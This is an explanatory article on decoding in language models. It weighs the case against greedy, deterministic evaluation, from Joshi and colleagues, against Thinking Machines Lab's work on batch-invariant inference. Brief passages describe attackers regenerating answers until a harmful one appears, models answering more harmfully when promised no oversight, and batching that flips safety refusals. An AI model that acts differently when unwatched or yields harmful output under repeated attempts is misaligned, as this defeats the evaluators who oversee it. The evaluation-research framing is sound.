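# Deterministic and distributional inference in language models: does greedy decoding hide important behaviour?

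## How a model's output is chosen, and four meanings of "deterministic"

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. A separate rule, the decoding policy, turns these probabilities into text. The simplest policy, greedy decoding, picks the most likely continuation at every step. Other policies draw continuations at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time.

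Most software gives the same output for the same input, and engineers rely on this when they test a program or trace a fault. Researchers disagree about whether engineers should want the same from language models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that one fixed answer per prompt conceals abilities, uncertainty and rare harmful behaviour. It responds to the company Thinking Machines Lab, which treats unplanned variation in a model's output as a bug and has shown how to remove it. It is hard to judge between the two positions partly because "deterministic" has several meanings, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

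### From probabilities to text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are positive numbers that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. The decoding policy picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. This repeats until the policy picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

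The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, start their survey of generation methods from this formula. For a prompt x and an answer y of n tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position t. A trained model therefore defines a distribution over all possible answers, although nobody could write that distribution out. The products shrink quickly. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of less than one in a billion, so "the most probable answer" to an open question may still be a very improbable piece of text.

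To compare the common decoding policies on a single step, suppose the prompt is "The best season to visit is" and only four tokens can follow: "spring" with probability 0.50, "autumn" with 0.30, "summer" with 0.15 and "winter" with 0.05. Greedy decoding picks "spring", as it would if the probability of "spring" were 0.99. Plain sampling returns "spring" about half the time and "winter" about one time in twenty.

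Temperature, a positive number T, changes how far apart the probabilities lie before the draw:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the same rule in terms of logits, which they divide by the temperature before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. Squaring the four probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, and dividing each by their sum, 0.365, raises "spring" to 0.685 and lowers "winter" to below 0.01. At T = 0.1 "spring" has 0.994. At T = 2 the exponent is 1/2, so the probabilities are replaced by their square roots before rescaling, which flattens the distribution. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, but as T approaches 0 all the probability moves to the most likely token, so "temperature 0" and "greedy decoding" refer to the same policy.

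Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens altogether. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from the set. With p = 0.9, "spring" and "autumn" together reach only 0.80, so the method also keeps "summer" and removes "winter".

| Next token | Plain sampling (T = 1) | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
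|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 0.500 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.379 | 0.526 |
| autumn | 0.300 | 0 | 0.247 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| summer | 0.150 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.208 | 0.158 |
| winter | 0.050 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.120 | 0 |

Many systems use temperature and top-p together, and the order in which they are applied can change the result. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) uses top-p to select the set from the model's original probabilities, then applies temperature only within that set. With p = 0.9 and T = 0.5, "summer" stays in the set with a probability of about 0.06. Applying temperature first raises the combined probability of "spring" and "autumn" to 0.93, so top-p excludes "summer". Two laboratories that both report "temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9" may therefore be sampling from different distributions.

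Holtzman and colleagues cut off the tail because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely at a given step but add up to a noticeable chance of picking something absurd, and one absurd token can make everything after it go wrong. In their experiments with GPT-2, a model from 2019, plain sampling drifted into incoherence, while methods that sought the most probable text fell into loops because each repetition of a phrase made another more probable. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. But looping has not entirely gone away. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance.

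Users of the newest commercial models often cannot choose between greedy decoding and sampling. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove temperature and top-p from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises developers moving to Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out both parameters because some values return an error. Google ignores both parameters from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards. Outsiders therefore cannot request a greedy answer from GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.6 Flash, so direct comparisons of greedy decoding with sampling have to use models that still offer the choice.

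### Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step without accounting for what follows. The whole answer it produces is therefore not necessarily the mode of the model's distribution over answers, that is, its most probable answer.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer, even in two steps. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The best continuation after A has probability 0.3, so the best answer beginning with A has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The best continuation after B has probability 0.9, so the best answer beginning with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, twice as high. Greedy decoding still chooses A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and never produces the more probable answer. Sampling the same model at temperature 1 would produce that answer in about 36 of 100 draws and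 the greedy answer in about 18.

Lowering the temperature does not help here. At T = 0.5 the probability of A rises from 0.6 to about 0.69, so the sampler more often chooses A and rules out the most probable answer. A lower temperature sharpens each next-token distribution separately, which is not the same as sharpening the distribution over complete answers.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives a longer example of the same kind, in which choosing a less probable token at the second step leads to a more probable sequence overall. Welleck and colleagues therefore classify greedy decoding as an approximate method for finding the most probable sequence. Joshi and colleagues are less precise, writing the greedy answer as the maximum of p(y | x) over whole answers. They add that in practice the maximum "is taken token by token", but choosing the most probable token at each step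 can produce a different text from the most probable whole answer.

It is hard to establish how often greedy decoding misses the most probable output, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) managed an exact search for machine translation systems of that time and compared the results with beam search, a more thorough relative of greedy decoding that carries several partial answers forward at once. Beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences. That translation was frequently empty, so missing it was often an advantage. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) studied a much smaller task, producing the inflected forms of single words. They found that greedy search often did find the most probable output,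 which was almost never empty.

Both results come from small, specialised models, and neither gives a rate for a current chatbot. But they cast doubt on the assumptions that the greedy answer is always the mode and that the mode is always a good answer.

### Four uses of the word

"Deterministic" most commonly means greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. With exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would always give the same answer to a given prompt, but on real servers small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

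Joshi and colleagues distinguish three further properties, which concern what stays the same when somebody repeats a request.

**Bitwise determinism** is the strictest meaning. The same request gives exactly the same output every time, whatever else the server is doing. According to Joshi and colleagues, this requires decoding without sampling, arithmetic that adds numbers in a fixed order, and hardware and software that do not change between runs. They accept that it is valuable for debugging and regression testing (checking that a change has not broken something that used to work), but they oppose making it the default for deployment and evaluation.

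Their first condition, no sampling, is stricter than repeatability requires. Computers normally produce "random" numbers with a generator that computes a long sequence from a starting number, the seed. Suppose the generator's next number, between 0 and 1, is 0.62. The sampler lays the season probabilities end to end, with "spring" covering 0 to 0.50 and "autumn" 0.50 to 0.80, so 0.62 selects "autumn". Restarting the generator with the same seed produces 0.62 again, and therefore "autumn", while a new seed gives a new draw. If the arithmetic is also reproducible, reusing the seed reproduces the entire sampled answer token for token.

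Greedy decoding and repeatability are therefore separate choices. An engineer can make sampling repeatable by recording the seed along with the prompt, while greedy decoding can fail to repeat because the arithmetic varies between runs. A seed parameter alone does not guarantee much on a commercial service. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI offered one while promising only "mostly consistent" output. Critics who object to seeing only greedy answers need not object to reproducible arithmetic. An observer who samples once per prompt with a fixed seed also sees only one answer to each, and has no particular reason to expect that answer to be typical.

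**Distributional reproducibility** means that the frequencies of answers stay the same, though individual answers may differ. If "autumn" makes up 30% of the answers on Monday, it should make up about 30% on Friday, on other hardware and under a different load. A small numerical disturbance that flips a near-tie will completely change a greedy answer but barely change these frequencies. Checking this property takes more than one request. With 100 independent samples, an outcome whose true share is 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so 25% on one day and 34% on another would not be surprising. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

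**Semantic stability** is the loosest property and probably the one users notice most. It means that the meaning or the result of the task stays the same when someone repeats the question or rephrases it slightly, even if the wording varies. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which the raw text changed considerably from run to run while the extracted answers, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, changed much less. When Google withdrew the temperature setting, it advised developers to "improve determinism" by writing explicit rules into the model's instructions. Such rules cannot guarantee identical text and can at most make the behaviour more uniform, so "determinism" there is closest to semantic stability.

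None of these properties can substitute for the others. A greedy, bitwise deterministic system can always answer "yes" to a question and always answer "no" to a paraphrase of it, so its output is perfectly repeatable but not semantically stable. A sampled model that answers "yes" in half of all runs, every week, has excellent distributional reproducibility but would be a poor adviser. Ten sampled answers can all be worded differently and still give the correct dose of a drug.

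### Scoring more than one answer

Much of the evidence about what greedy decoding leaves out comes from sampling several answers to the same prompt and scoring them together, by majority vote or pass@k.

A majority vote samples k responses and returns the most common final answer, ignoring differences in reasoning or wording. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used this method on reasoning problems with up to 40 samples per question. Later papers call it self-consistency or sometimes best-of-k.

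Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability q, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − q)^k.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats the vote as a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an estimate from repeated random draws, of the probability that the model gives to each final answer. With enough samples, the vote settles on the most probable final answer, which may not be the answer in the most probable text. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, suppose that every continuation of A ends in the answer 12, however it is worded, while the most probable continuation of B ends in 15. The most probable single text then gives 15, but the answer 12 has a total probability of 0.6, so both the vote and greedy decoding return 12. Greedy decoding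 can therefore miss the most probable text and still find the most probable answer, and only measurement can show how often the greedy answer and the vote differ.

Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model gives the right answer to a question in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 50%, a majority vote over many samples will almost certainly be wrong, but pass@10 is about 0.97. A high pass@10 is useful to someone who can recognise the right answer among the ten, as a programmer can by running tests on code, but much less useful to someone who can't.

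Estimating pass@k takes some care. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting the observed success rate into the formula above gives results that are consistently too low. The alternative it proposed is to draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k answers picked from the n, without replacement, are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 5, it is 56/252, so the estimate is 0.78, compared with 0.67 from the simpler calculation. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula assumes the n answers are independent draws from the model's distribution. Identical greedy answers don't meet this assumption, because if greedy decoding fails once on a bitwise deterministic system, it fails on all ten attempts, and the repeats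 add no information.

On the season prompt, a thousand greedy runs would all return "spring", whether the model gave "spring" a probability of 0.99, 0.50 or 0.26. An observer who sees only greedy answers can't tell which probability the model assigned.

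## The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic inference because a single greedy answer leaves out information. An ordinary program behaves like a function f(x), with one output for each input x. A language model, they argue, is instead a conditional distribution p(y | x), which gives a probability to every possible answer y to the prompt x. The decoding policy determines how much of that distribution an observer sees.

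Joshi and colleagues argue that engineers have learned from ordinary software to expect one output for each input, and now judge models by a single answer that may be untypical. They claim that testing models on one greedy answer per question rewards memorising benchmarks, hides abilities that appear only when a model tries several answers, reduces many lines of reasoning to one, and makes models look safer than they are.

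They want variation to reflect the model's own uncertainty, and they count variation from rounding errors as noise. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, by contrast, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025) trace unpredictable output partly to rounding in computer arithmetic and present it as an unintentional step toward open-ended intelligence. Psychologists have a similar debate about people. *Noise in Cognition* (2024) proposes that the brain approximates probabilistic inference by sampling, and that randomness drives the search for alternative hypotheses. Even if that is right about brains, it doesn't follow that sampling helps a language model.

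### Success as a share of the distribution

The four claims use the same mathematical definitions. For each prompt x, Joshi and colleagues define a success set S(x) that contains every successful answer. For an arithmetic problem, this is every text that ends in the right number, regardless of wording or method. A decoding policy e turns the model's distribution into a distribution over answers, K_e(y | x). Greedy decoding puts all the probability on one text, plain sampling leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and a majority vote produces a distribution different from both.

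The probability of success is the share of K_e that falls inside the success set, averaged over prompts:

$$P_{\text{succ}}(e) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{y \in S(x)} K_e(y \mid x)\right]$$

Greedy decoding produces only one answer to a prompt, so the total probability of any set of answers is either 0 or 1, whereas under the model's own distribution it can also be anything in between.

Suppose a model begins its answer to an arithmetic problem with "The" (probability 0.40), "First" (0.35) or "We" (0.25). Every continuation of "The" ends in the same wrong number, and every continuation of the other two ends in the right one. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and always fails, while a single sample falls in the success set 60% of the time. A majority vote over nine samples succeeds when at least five are right. Joshi and colleagues use the same success probability of 0.6 and calculate that this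 happens about 73% of the time.

They define exploration gain as the score of a method that uses k samples minus the score of one greedy answer. On this prompt it is 0.73 − 0 = 0.73, with no change to the model. They use "hidden majority" for cases like this one, in which most samples give the right answer but the greedy answer is wrong.

Conversely, if all the continuations of "The" are right and all the others are wrong, greedy decoding always succeeds on a problem that the model gets wrong in 60% of samples.

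| Where "The" leads | Probability of the success set | Greedy | One sample | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Right number | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of problem, all three policies would score 50%. The framework therefore proves that greedy decoding can fail on a problem even when the model's distribution makes success probable, but not that it understates the model's chance of success more often than it overstates it. Only measurements on real models can settle that.

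Joshi and colleagues overstate the benefit of voting when they write that the vote's chance of success can approach certainty as the number of samples grows, if a single sample is right with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. With two possible answers, this holds only above 0.5. At 0.4, the vote succeeds 27% of the time with nine samples and only about 5% of the time with 63, because more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. With three possible answers, 0.4 can be enough if the two wrong answers have a probability of 0.3 each.

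The framework predicts that sampling will help most on prompts where the model is moderately unsure. If a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, the vote across samples will almost always match the greedy answer. If it spreads its probability evenly, no answer has a dependable majority and extra samples help little. Joshi and colleagues report this pattern in their classification experiments, and suggest that operators could save money by drawing several samples only for moderately uncertain prompts. But measuring the spread of answers also takes several samples, so operators would need a cheaper way to find these prompts.

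### Memorised benchmarks and the example of GLUE

Joshi and colleagues base the claim about memorisation on the history of GLUE, a 2018 benchmark that combined nine tests of language understanding. In one test, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Each example had one correct label, each model gave one label, and the leaderboard reported a single average. Within about two years, leading models matched or passed the estimated human score.

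Later research showed that the scores had overstated the models' understanding. Annotators had left accidental patterns in the examples, and models learned to use these as shortcuts. Accuracy dropped sharply when researchers rephrased the test items. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a finite set of questions with one scored output each gives developers a target that a model can hit without acquiring the skill being tested.

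Joshi and colleagues see the same structure in current tests of language models. The model writes a text, a script extracts one label or number from it, and the evaluator compares that with the answer key. This ignores the other answers the model might have given. They would rather measure how reliably a model answers correctly across different wordings of the question and different samples from its distribution.

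The history of GLUE supports only part of this argument, because it is better evidence for varying the questions than for sampling several answers to each. Researchers exposed the shortcuts by changing the questions, which is also possible with greedy decoding. Sampling ten answers to an unchanged question does little to reveal memorisation, because a model that has memorised the answer will probably give it in most of the ten.

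Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on rewritten versions of four GLUE tasks. They divided each model's accuracy on the rewritten items by its accuracy on the originals, and found that a majority vote over ten samples usually preserved more accuracy than one greedy answer. This comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of attempts. The ratio also rises if accuracy on the original items falls, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean better answers. These problems don't make the result wrong, but the experiment doesn't isolate memorisation.

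### Abilities and lines of reasoning

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if it seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Joshi and colleagues argue that such an ability is a property of the model and the decoding policy together. A model may give considerable probability to successful answers even when its greedy answer fails, and an evaluator who looks only at the greedy answer will then record the ability as missing. Joshi and colleagues point to methods that depend on trying alternatives, such as majority voting and tree of thought, which develops several partial solutions and continues with the most promising.

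To study reasoning, they propose sampling 8 to 32 chains of thought (the working a model writes before its final answer) for each question and joining them into a graph. A program splits each chain into steps, represents each step as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and merges partial chains whose numbers are similar enough. Chains that begin the same way share a path until they diverge.

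In one example from Joshi and colleagues, the problem is to work out how much money a school can donate after selling adult and child tickets over two days. A solver can add up the sales by day or by type of ticket, and both methods give the right total. In their drawing of the graph, the greedy chain follows one branch and contains a mistake near the end, while a different branch reaches the correct answer. Someone who read only the greedy chain would not see the correct solution or know that the model had alternatives. Joshi and colleagues therefore object to treating one chain of thought as "the model's reasoning".

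They sort questions by comparing the greedy chain with the samples. In a "collapsed failure", the greedy answer is wrong but at least one sampled answer is right. In a "brittle success", the greedy answer is right but fewer than, for example, 30% of the samples are. A "robust success" requires a correct greedy answer, at least two distinct correct methods and a substantial share of correct samples. Brittle successes deserve as much attention as collapsed failures, because on these questions a greedy test overstates what the model can do.

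A failure counts as collapsed if at least one of 16 answers is correct, which is a low bar and the same standard as pass@k. Joshi and colleagues go further and write that the model "knows" how to solve such a problem. Their experiments on classification, summarisation and reasoning all compare several samples with one greedy answer, so the experiments can't separate the effect of random sampling from the effect of extra attempts. They also describe a summarisation run with one random sample per article, which would help to separate the two, but they report no score for it.

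### Rare harmful answers

The safety argument applies the same mathematics to harmful answers instead of successful ones. Let q be the probability that one sampled answer to a prompt is harmful. The pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − q)^k, then gives the probability that at least one of k independent samples is harmful. With q = 0.01 and k = 16, this is about 0.15. An evaluator who sees only a harmless greedy answer will record zero risk for that prompt, however many samples users later draw.

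Joshi and colleagues use a "deterministic illusion index" to measure how much of the risk greedy decoding hides. The index is the difference between the share of attack prompts that produce a harmful answer within k samples and the share that produce one under greedy decoding, divided by the k-sample share. If 30% of prompts succeed within eight samples and 6% succeed under greedy decoding, the index is (0.30 − 0.06) / 0.30 = 0.8, so a greedy test would miss four fifths of the risk.

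Counting the best of many attempts is easier to justify here than in a test of ability. An attacker can press "regenerate" until a harmful answer appears and will usually recognise it, so an evaluator who counts any harmful answer among k is measuring something an attacker can exploit. The formula does not determine how large q is for real models or whether greedy answers tend to be harmless when samples are not. Joshi and colleagues also claim that the hidden share grows as models become more capable. This does not follow from any formula, and they support it with a table of simulation results.

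### Where they accept determinism

Joshi and colleagues call bitwise determinism essential for debugging, regression tests, forensic analysis and scientific audits. In the last two, an investigator has to replay exactly what a system did. They also accept it for some on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has just generated. The software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them need to assign the same probabilities to those answers. Joshi and colleagues consider the engineering effort worthwhile for all these uses.

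They recommend reporting a model's score as a curve over the number of samples, together with its spread, and stating the decoding policy beside every result. They want benchmarks to include rephrased questions, and benchmark publishers to release all the sampled answers so others can analyse them. They also want companies that run models to offer both deterministic and random modes and to probe their systems regularly with repeated samples.

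Joshi and colleagues also want evaluators to fix the decoding policy, the random seeds and the number of samples, which considerably narrows their disagreement with Thinking Machines Lab. Reproducible arithmetic would make such evaluations easier to check, because a laboratory could regenerate any sampled answer from its seed.

Joshi and colleagues blur this point when they describe greedy decoding as the "deterministic inference" that Thinking Machines Lab advocates. Their experiments vary the decoding policy, and none compares reproducible arithmetic with ordinary arithmetic under the same policy. So they have not tested their conclusion that too much effort on bitwise determinism can undermine distributional reproducibility and semantic stability. Their main objection to reproducible arithmetic itself is that it slows the system down and complicates the engineering. The four claims are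 objections to looking at one answer per prompt, and they would apply equally to a server whose arithmetic varied from run to run.

### Simulated values and a placeholder

Joshi and colleagues present their results as empirical findings, but their captions show that several are unusable as measurements. They refer to "simulated values" in the caption of the table that summarises the reasoning results, and they introduce the main trend with the words "In our simulations" in the caption of the table that compares attack success across models. Neither caption explains the simulation. The figure that should show classification accuracy rising with the number of samples is labelled "Placeholder", yet they describe its curves in detail and report typical gains of 10 to 20 percentage points by 16 samples.

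The second and newest version of the paper keeps all three labels. In the limitations section, Joshi and colleagues discuss the choice of models, sampling settings, possible contamination of the test data and changes in infrastructure, but not the simulated numbers.

Results without such a label have problems too, because some of them disagree with each other:

| Result | One place in the paper | Another place |
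|---|---|---|
| Gain from sampling for LLaMA-3 8B on sentiment classification | about 20 points | about 6 points |
| Gain in following summary instructions with eight samples | 16 points for LLaMA-3, 19 for Mixtral-8×22B | 10 to 13 points for the larger recent models |
| LLaMA-3 8B's accuracy ratios on rewritten GLUE items, with sampling | a range of 0.89 to 0.96 | individual values of 0.80 and 0.86 |

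The 20-point gain for LLaMA-3 8B comes from the description of the placeholder figure, so the 6-point gain may be more reliable. The other two disagreements have no such explanation. Joshi and colleagues also list results for a LLaMA-3 model with 7 billion parameters alongside the 8-billion one, although Meta released the original Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their discussion of two summary figures on reasoning has question marks where the figure numbers should be.

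The safety charts have a different fault, which is that they compare one random sample with many and do not show greedy decoding. Joshi and colleagues plot the formula 1 − (1 − q)^k and label the curve for k = 1 as greedy decoding, but at k = 1 the formula gives q, the probability that one random sample is harmful. If q is 0.02, one random sample is harmful 2% of the time, whereas the greedy answer is either always harmful or never harmful, assuming exact arithmetic.

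Joshi and colleagues also define measures of how much more often a model gives harmful answers when the prompt includes a promise that nobody will check its answers. They write that this difference is often much larger in the tail of the distribution than in the most likely answer, but they report no values for it.

The models are also old. The newest that Joshi and colleagues name include GPT-4o, LLaMA-3 and the distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, all well behind the leading systems of late 2026. Even sound measurements on these models would need repeating before anyone applied them to current ones.

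None of this affects the formulas, which don't depend on experiments. A greedy answer can fail where most samples succeed, and it can look harmless where one sample in a hundred is dangerous. But the thesis also depends on how often either happens in real models, which has to be judged largely from other researchers' measurements.

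## The case for deterministic inference

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet on an ordinary server the same prompt often produces different texts. Horace He described a test of this in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

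Thinking Machines Lab traces this variation to the server's arithmetic and argues that engineers should repair it like any other fault.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. In a format with three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because there is no room for the rest of 1253.4. Every addition rounds in this way, so the grouping of a sum can change its result:

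$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first calculation, the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to a huge number. Thinking Machines Lab also added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact total was zero.

A language model adds up thousands of products for every token, and the order of addition can change the result. The programs that do this work on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, mostly add in the same order for inputs of the same size. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would therefore give the same answers twice. Many engineers had attributed varying outputs to the GPU's parallel design, believing that whichever part of the chip finishes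 first has its result added first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave an explanation of this kind, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes.

But each user controls only one of those requests. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) shows how batch size changes the way a server adds four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the batch contains a single row of numbers, two processors share the row and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds from left to right, ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits. The number of other users therefore affects the rounding, even though no data passes between their requests.

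These differences usually leave the text unchanged, because they affect which token greedy decoding picks only when two tokens are almost tied for first place. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, after the same preceding text, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead. Both probabilities shifted by about three percentage points, far more than a single rounding error, because errors build up as the calculation passes through the model's layers.

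Once two runs differ by one token, the model is continuing two different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling several at once. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs shared almost no further stretch of text.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured changes in token probabilities rather than changes in the output text. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of accelerator, 50 times per configuration. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Almost all the large variations occurred at probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

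Softmax accounts for that pattern. With two candidate tokens, the probability p of the first depends on the gap between their logits, and a small change δ in the gap changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.1 points. Fu and colleagues found noise of similar size in every model and on every accelerator. They conclude that a model's stability depends mainly on how often competing tokens have similar probabilities and how long its answers are.

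### How much results vary at temperature 0

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five models through commercial services on eight multiple-choice tasks, running each task ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. With a few solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did not produce the same text in all ten runs for any of 100 college mathematics questions, and it chose the same option every time for only half of them. On a navigation task, its text was identical across all ten runs for 46% of questions, but its choice was identical for 99.6%, so semantic stability can be high without bitwise determinism. Llama-3-8B, which they ran on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, produced identical output every time.

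The same study also reports a gap of up to 70% between best and worst performance. For the best case, Atil and colleagues counted a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and for the worst case, only if all ten did. For Mixtral on college mathematics, the best case was 75% and the worst case was 3%. No single run had either score, although the gap is easy to misread as a difference between two runs.

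Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding in 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. That is fewer than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The length of the answers to the competition problems had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, which makes it hard to show that a method has shortened a model's reasoning.

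Higher precision removed most of the variation. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, while the 32-bit format, FP32, stores 23. Switching to FP32 reduced the share of the 500 problems with divergent answers from over 90% to 2.2%, but doubled the memory and time needed.

The average score varies less on larger tests because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out. *MemCode* (2026) ran a 1,540-question test six times with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, and the best and worst totals differed by 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, still uses temperature 0 where models allow it. It does not guarantee identical results across runs, but argues that the remaining variation is much smaller than sampling would produce and smaller than the score gaps counted as meaningful.

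An average can stay stable even when an individual answer changes in a way that matters. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batching alone could make a model comply with a harmful request it had refused, or refuse one it had answered. An automatic scorer found that the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases for three small models. Kadadekar read 63 of the flagged answers and found that only 17 had really changed, which lowers the rate to about 0.16%. In a larger comparison of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Batching alone therefore seems to be a minor risk, but a company that has to explain one of these answers would still want to reproduce it.

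All these measurements come from models that are small or well behind the leading systems of late 2026. The mechanism applies to any server whose order of addition changes with load, but the size of the effect in the newest models is an open question.

### Making the arithmetic independent of the batch

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab had to change three kinds of operation to achieve this. The simplest is RMSNorm, which rescales the numbers that pass between layers. One processor now handles each row from start to finish, even when a small batch leaves other processors idle. For matrix multiplication, the company divided the work the same way for all batch sizes, which made it about 20% slower than the standard library.

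Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, was harder to make batch-invariant. In a long text, the sum is too large for one processor to finish quickly, so kernels normally split it into enough pieces to keep the hardware busy. They might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 under one load and a different number under another. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size at 256 tokens, so the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With all three changes, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

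The price is speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on the same kernels and reduced the slowdown, while later studies found much larger ones under other conditions. Their figures are easier to compare as the time needed for the same work, with ordinary inference set to 1:

| Measured by | Test | Time with batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
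| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers | 1.6 |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, 256 requests, average for two attention kernels | 1.3 |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests | 2.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | three large models, several workloads | up to 3.8 |

The tests used different models, hardware and loads, so the table does not show that the kernels have become slower. In the test by Gond and colleagues, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but all of them had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

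Two newer methods avoid most of this slowdown. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, then recompute it in short stretches with a fixed order of addition. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. For more than half of the requests, the server never had to go back, and it runs the check only for users who ask for repeatability. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix the batch size instead. Their system processes each prompt separately, then pads every later batch to 256 places with dummy entries. It produced between 15% and 324% more output per second than the batch-invariant mode it replaced. On a quiet server, most of the work would be wasted on dummy entries, so the method suits large evaluations and training runs better than a chatbot with few users.

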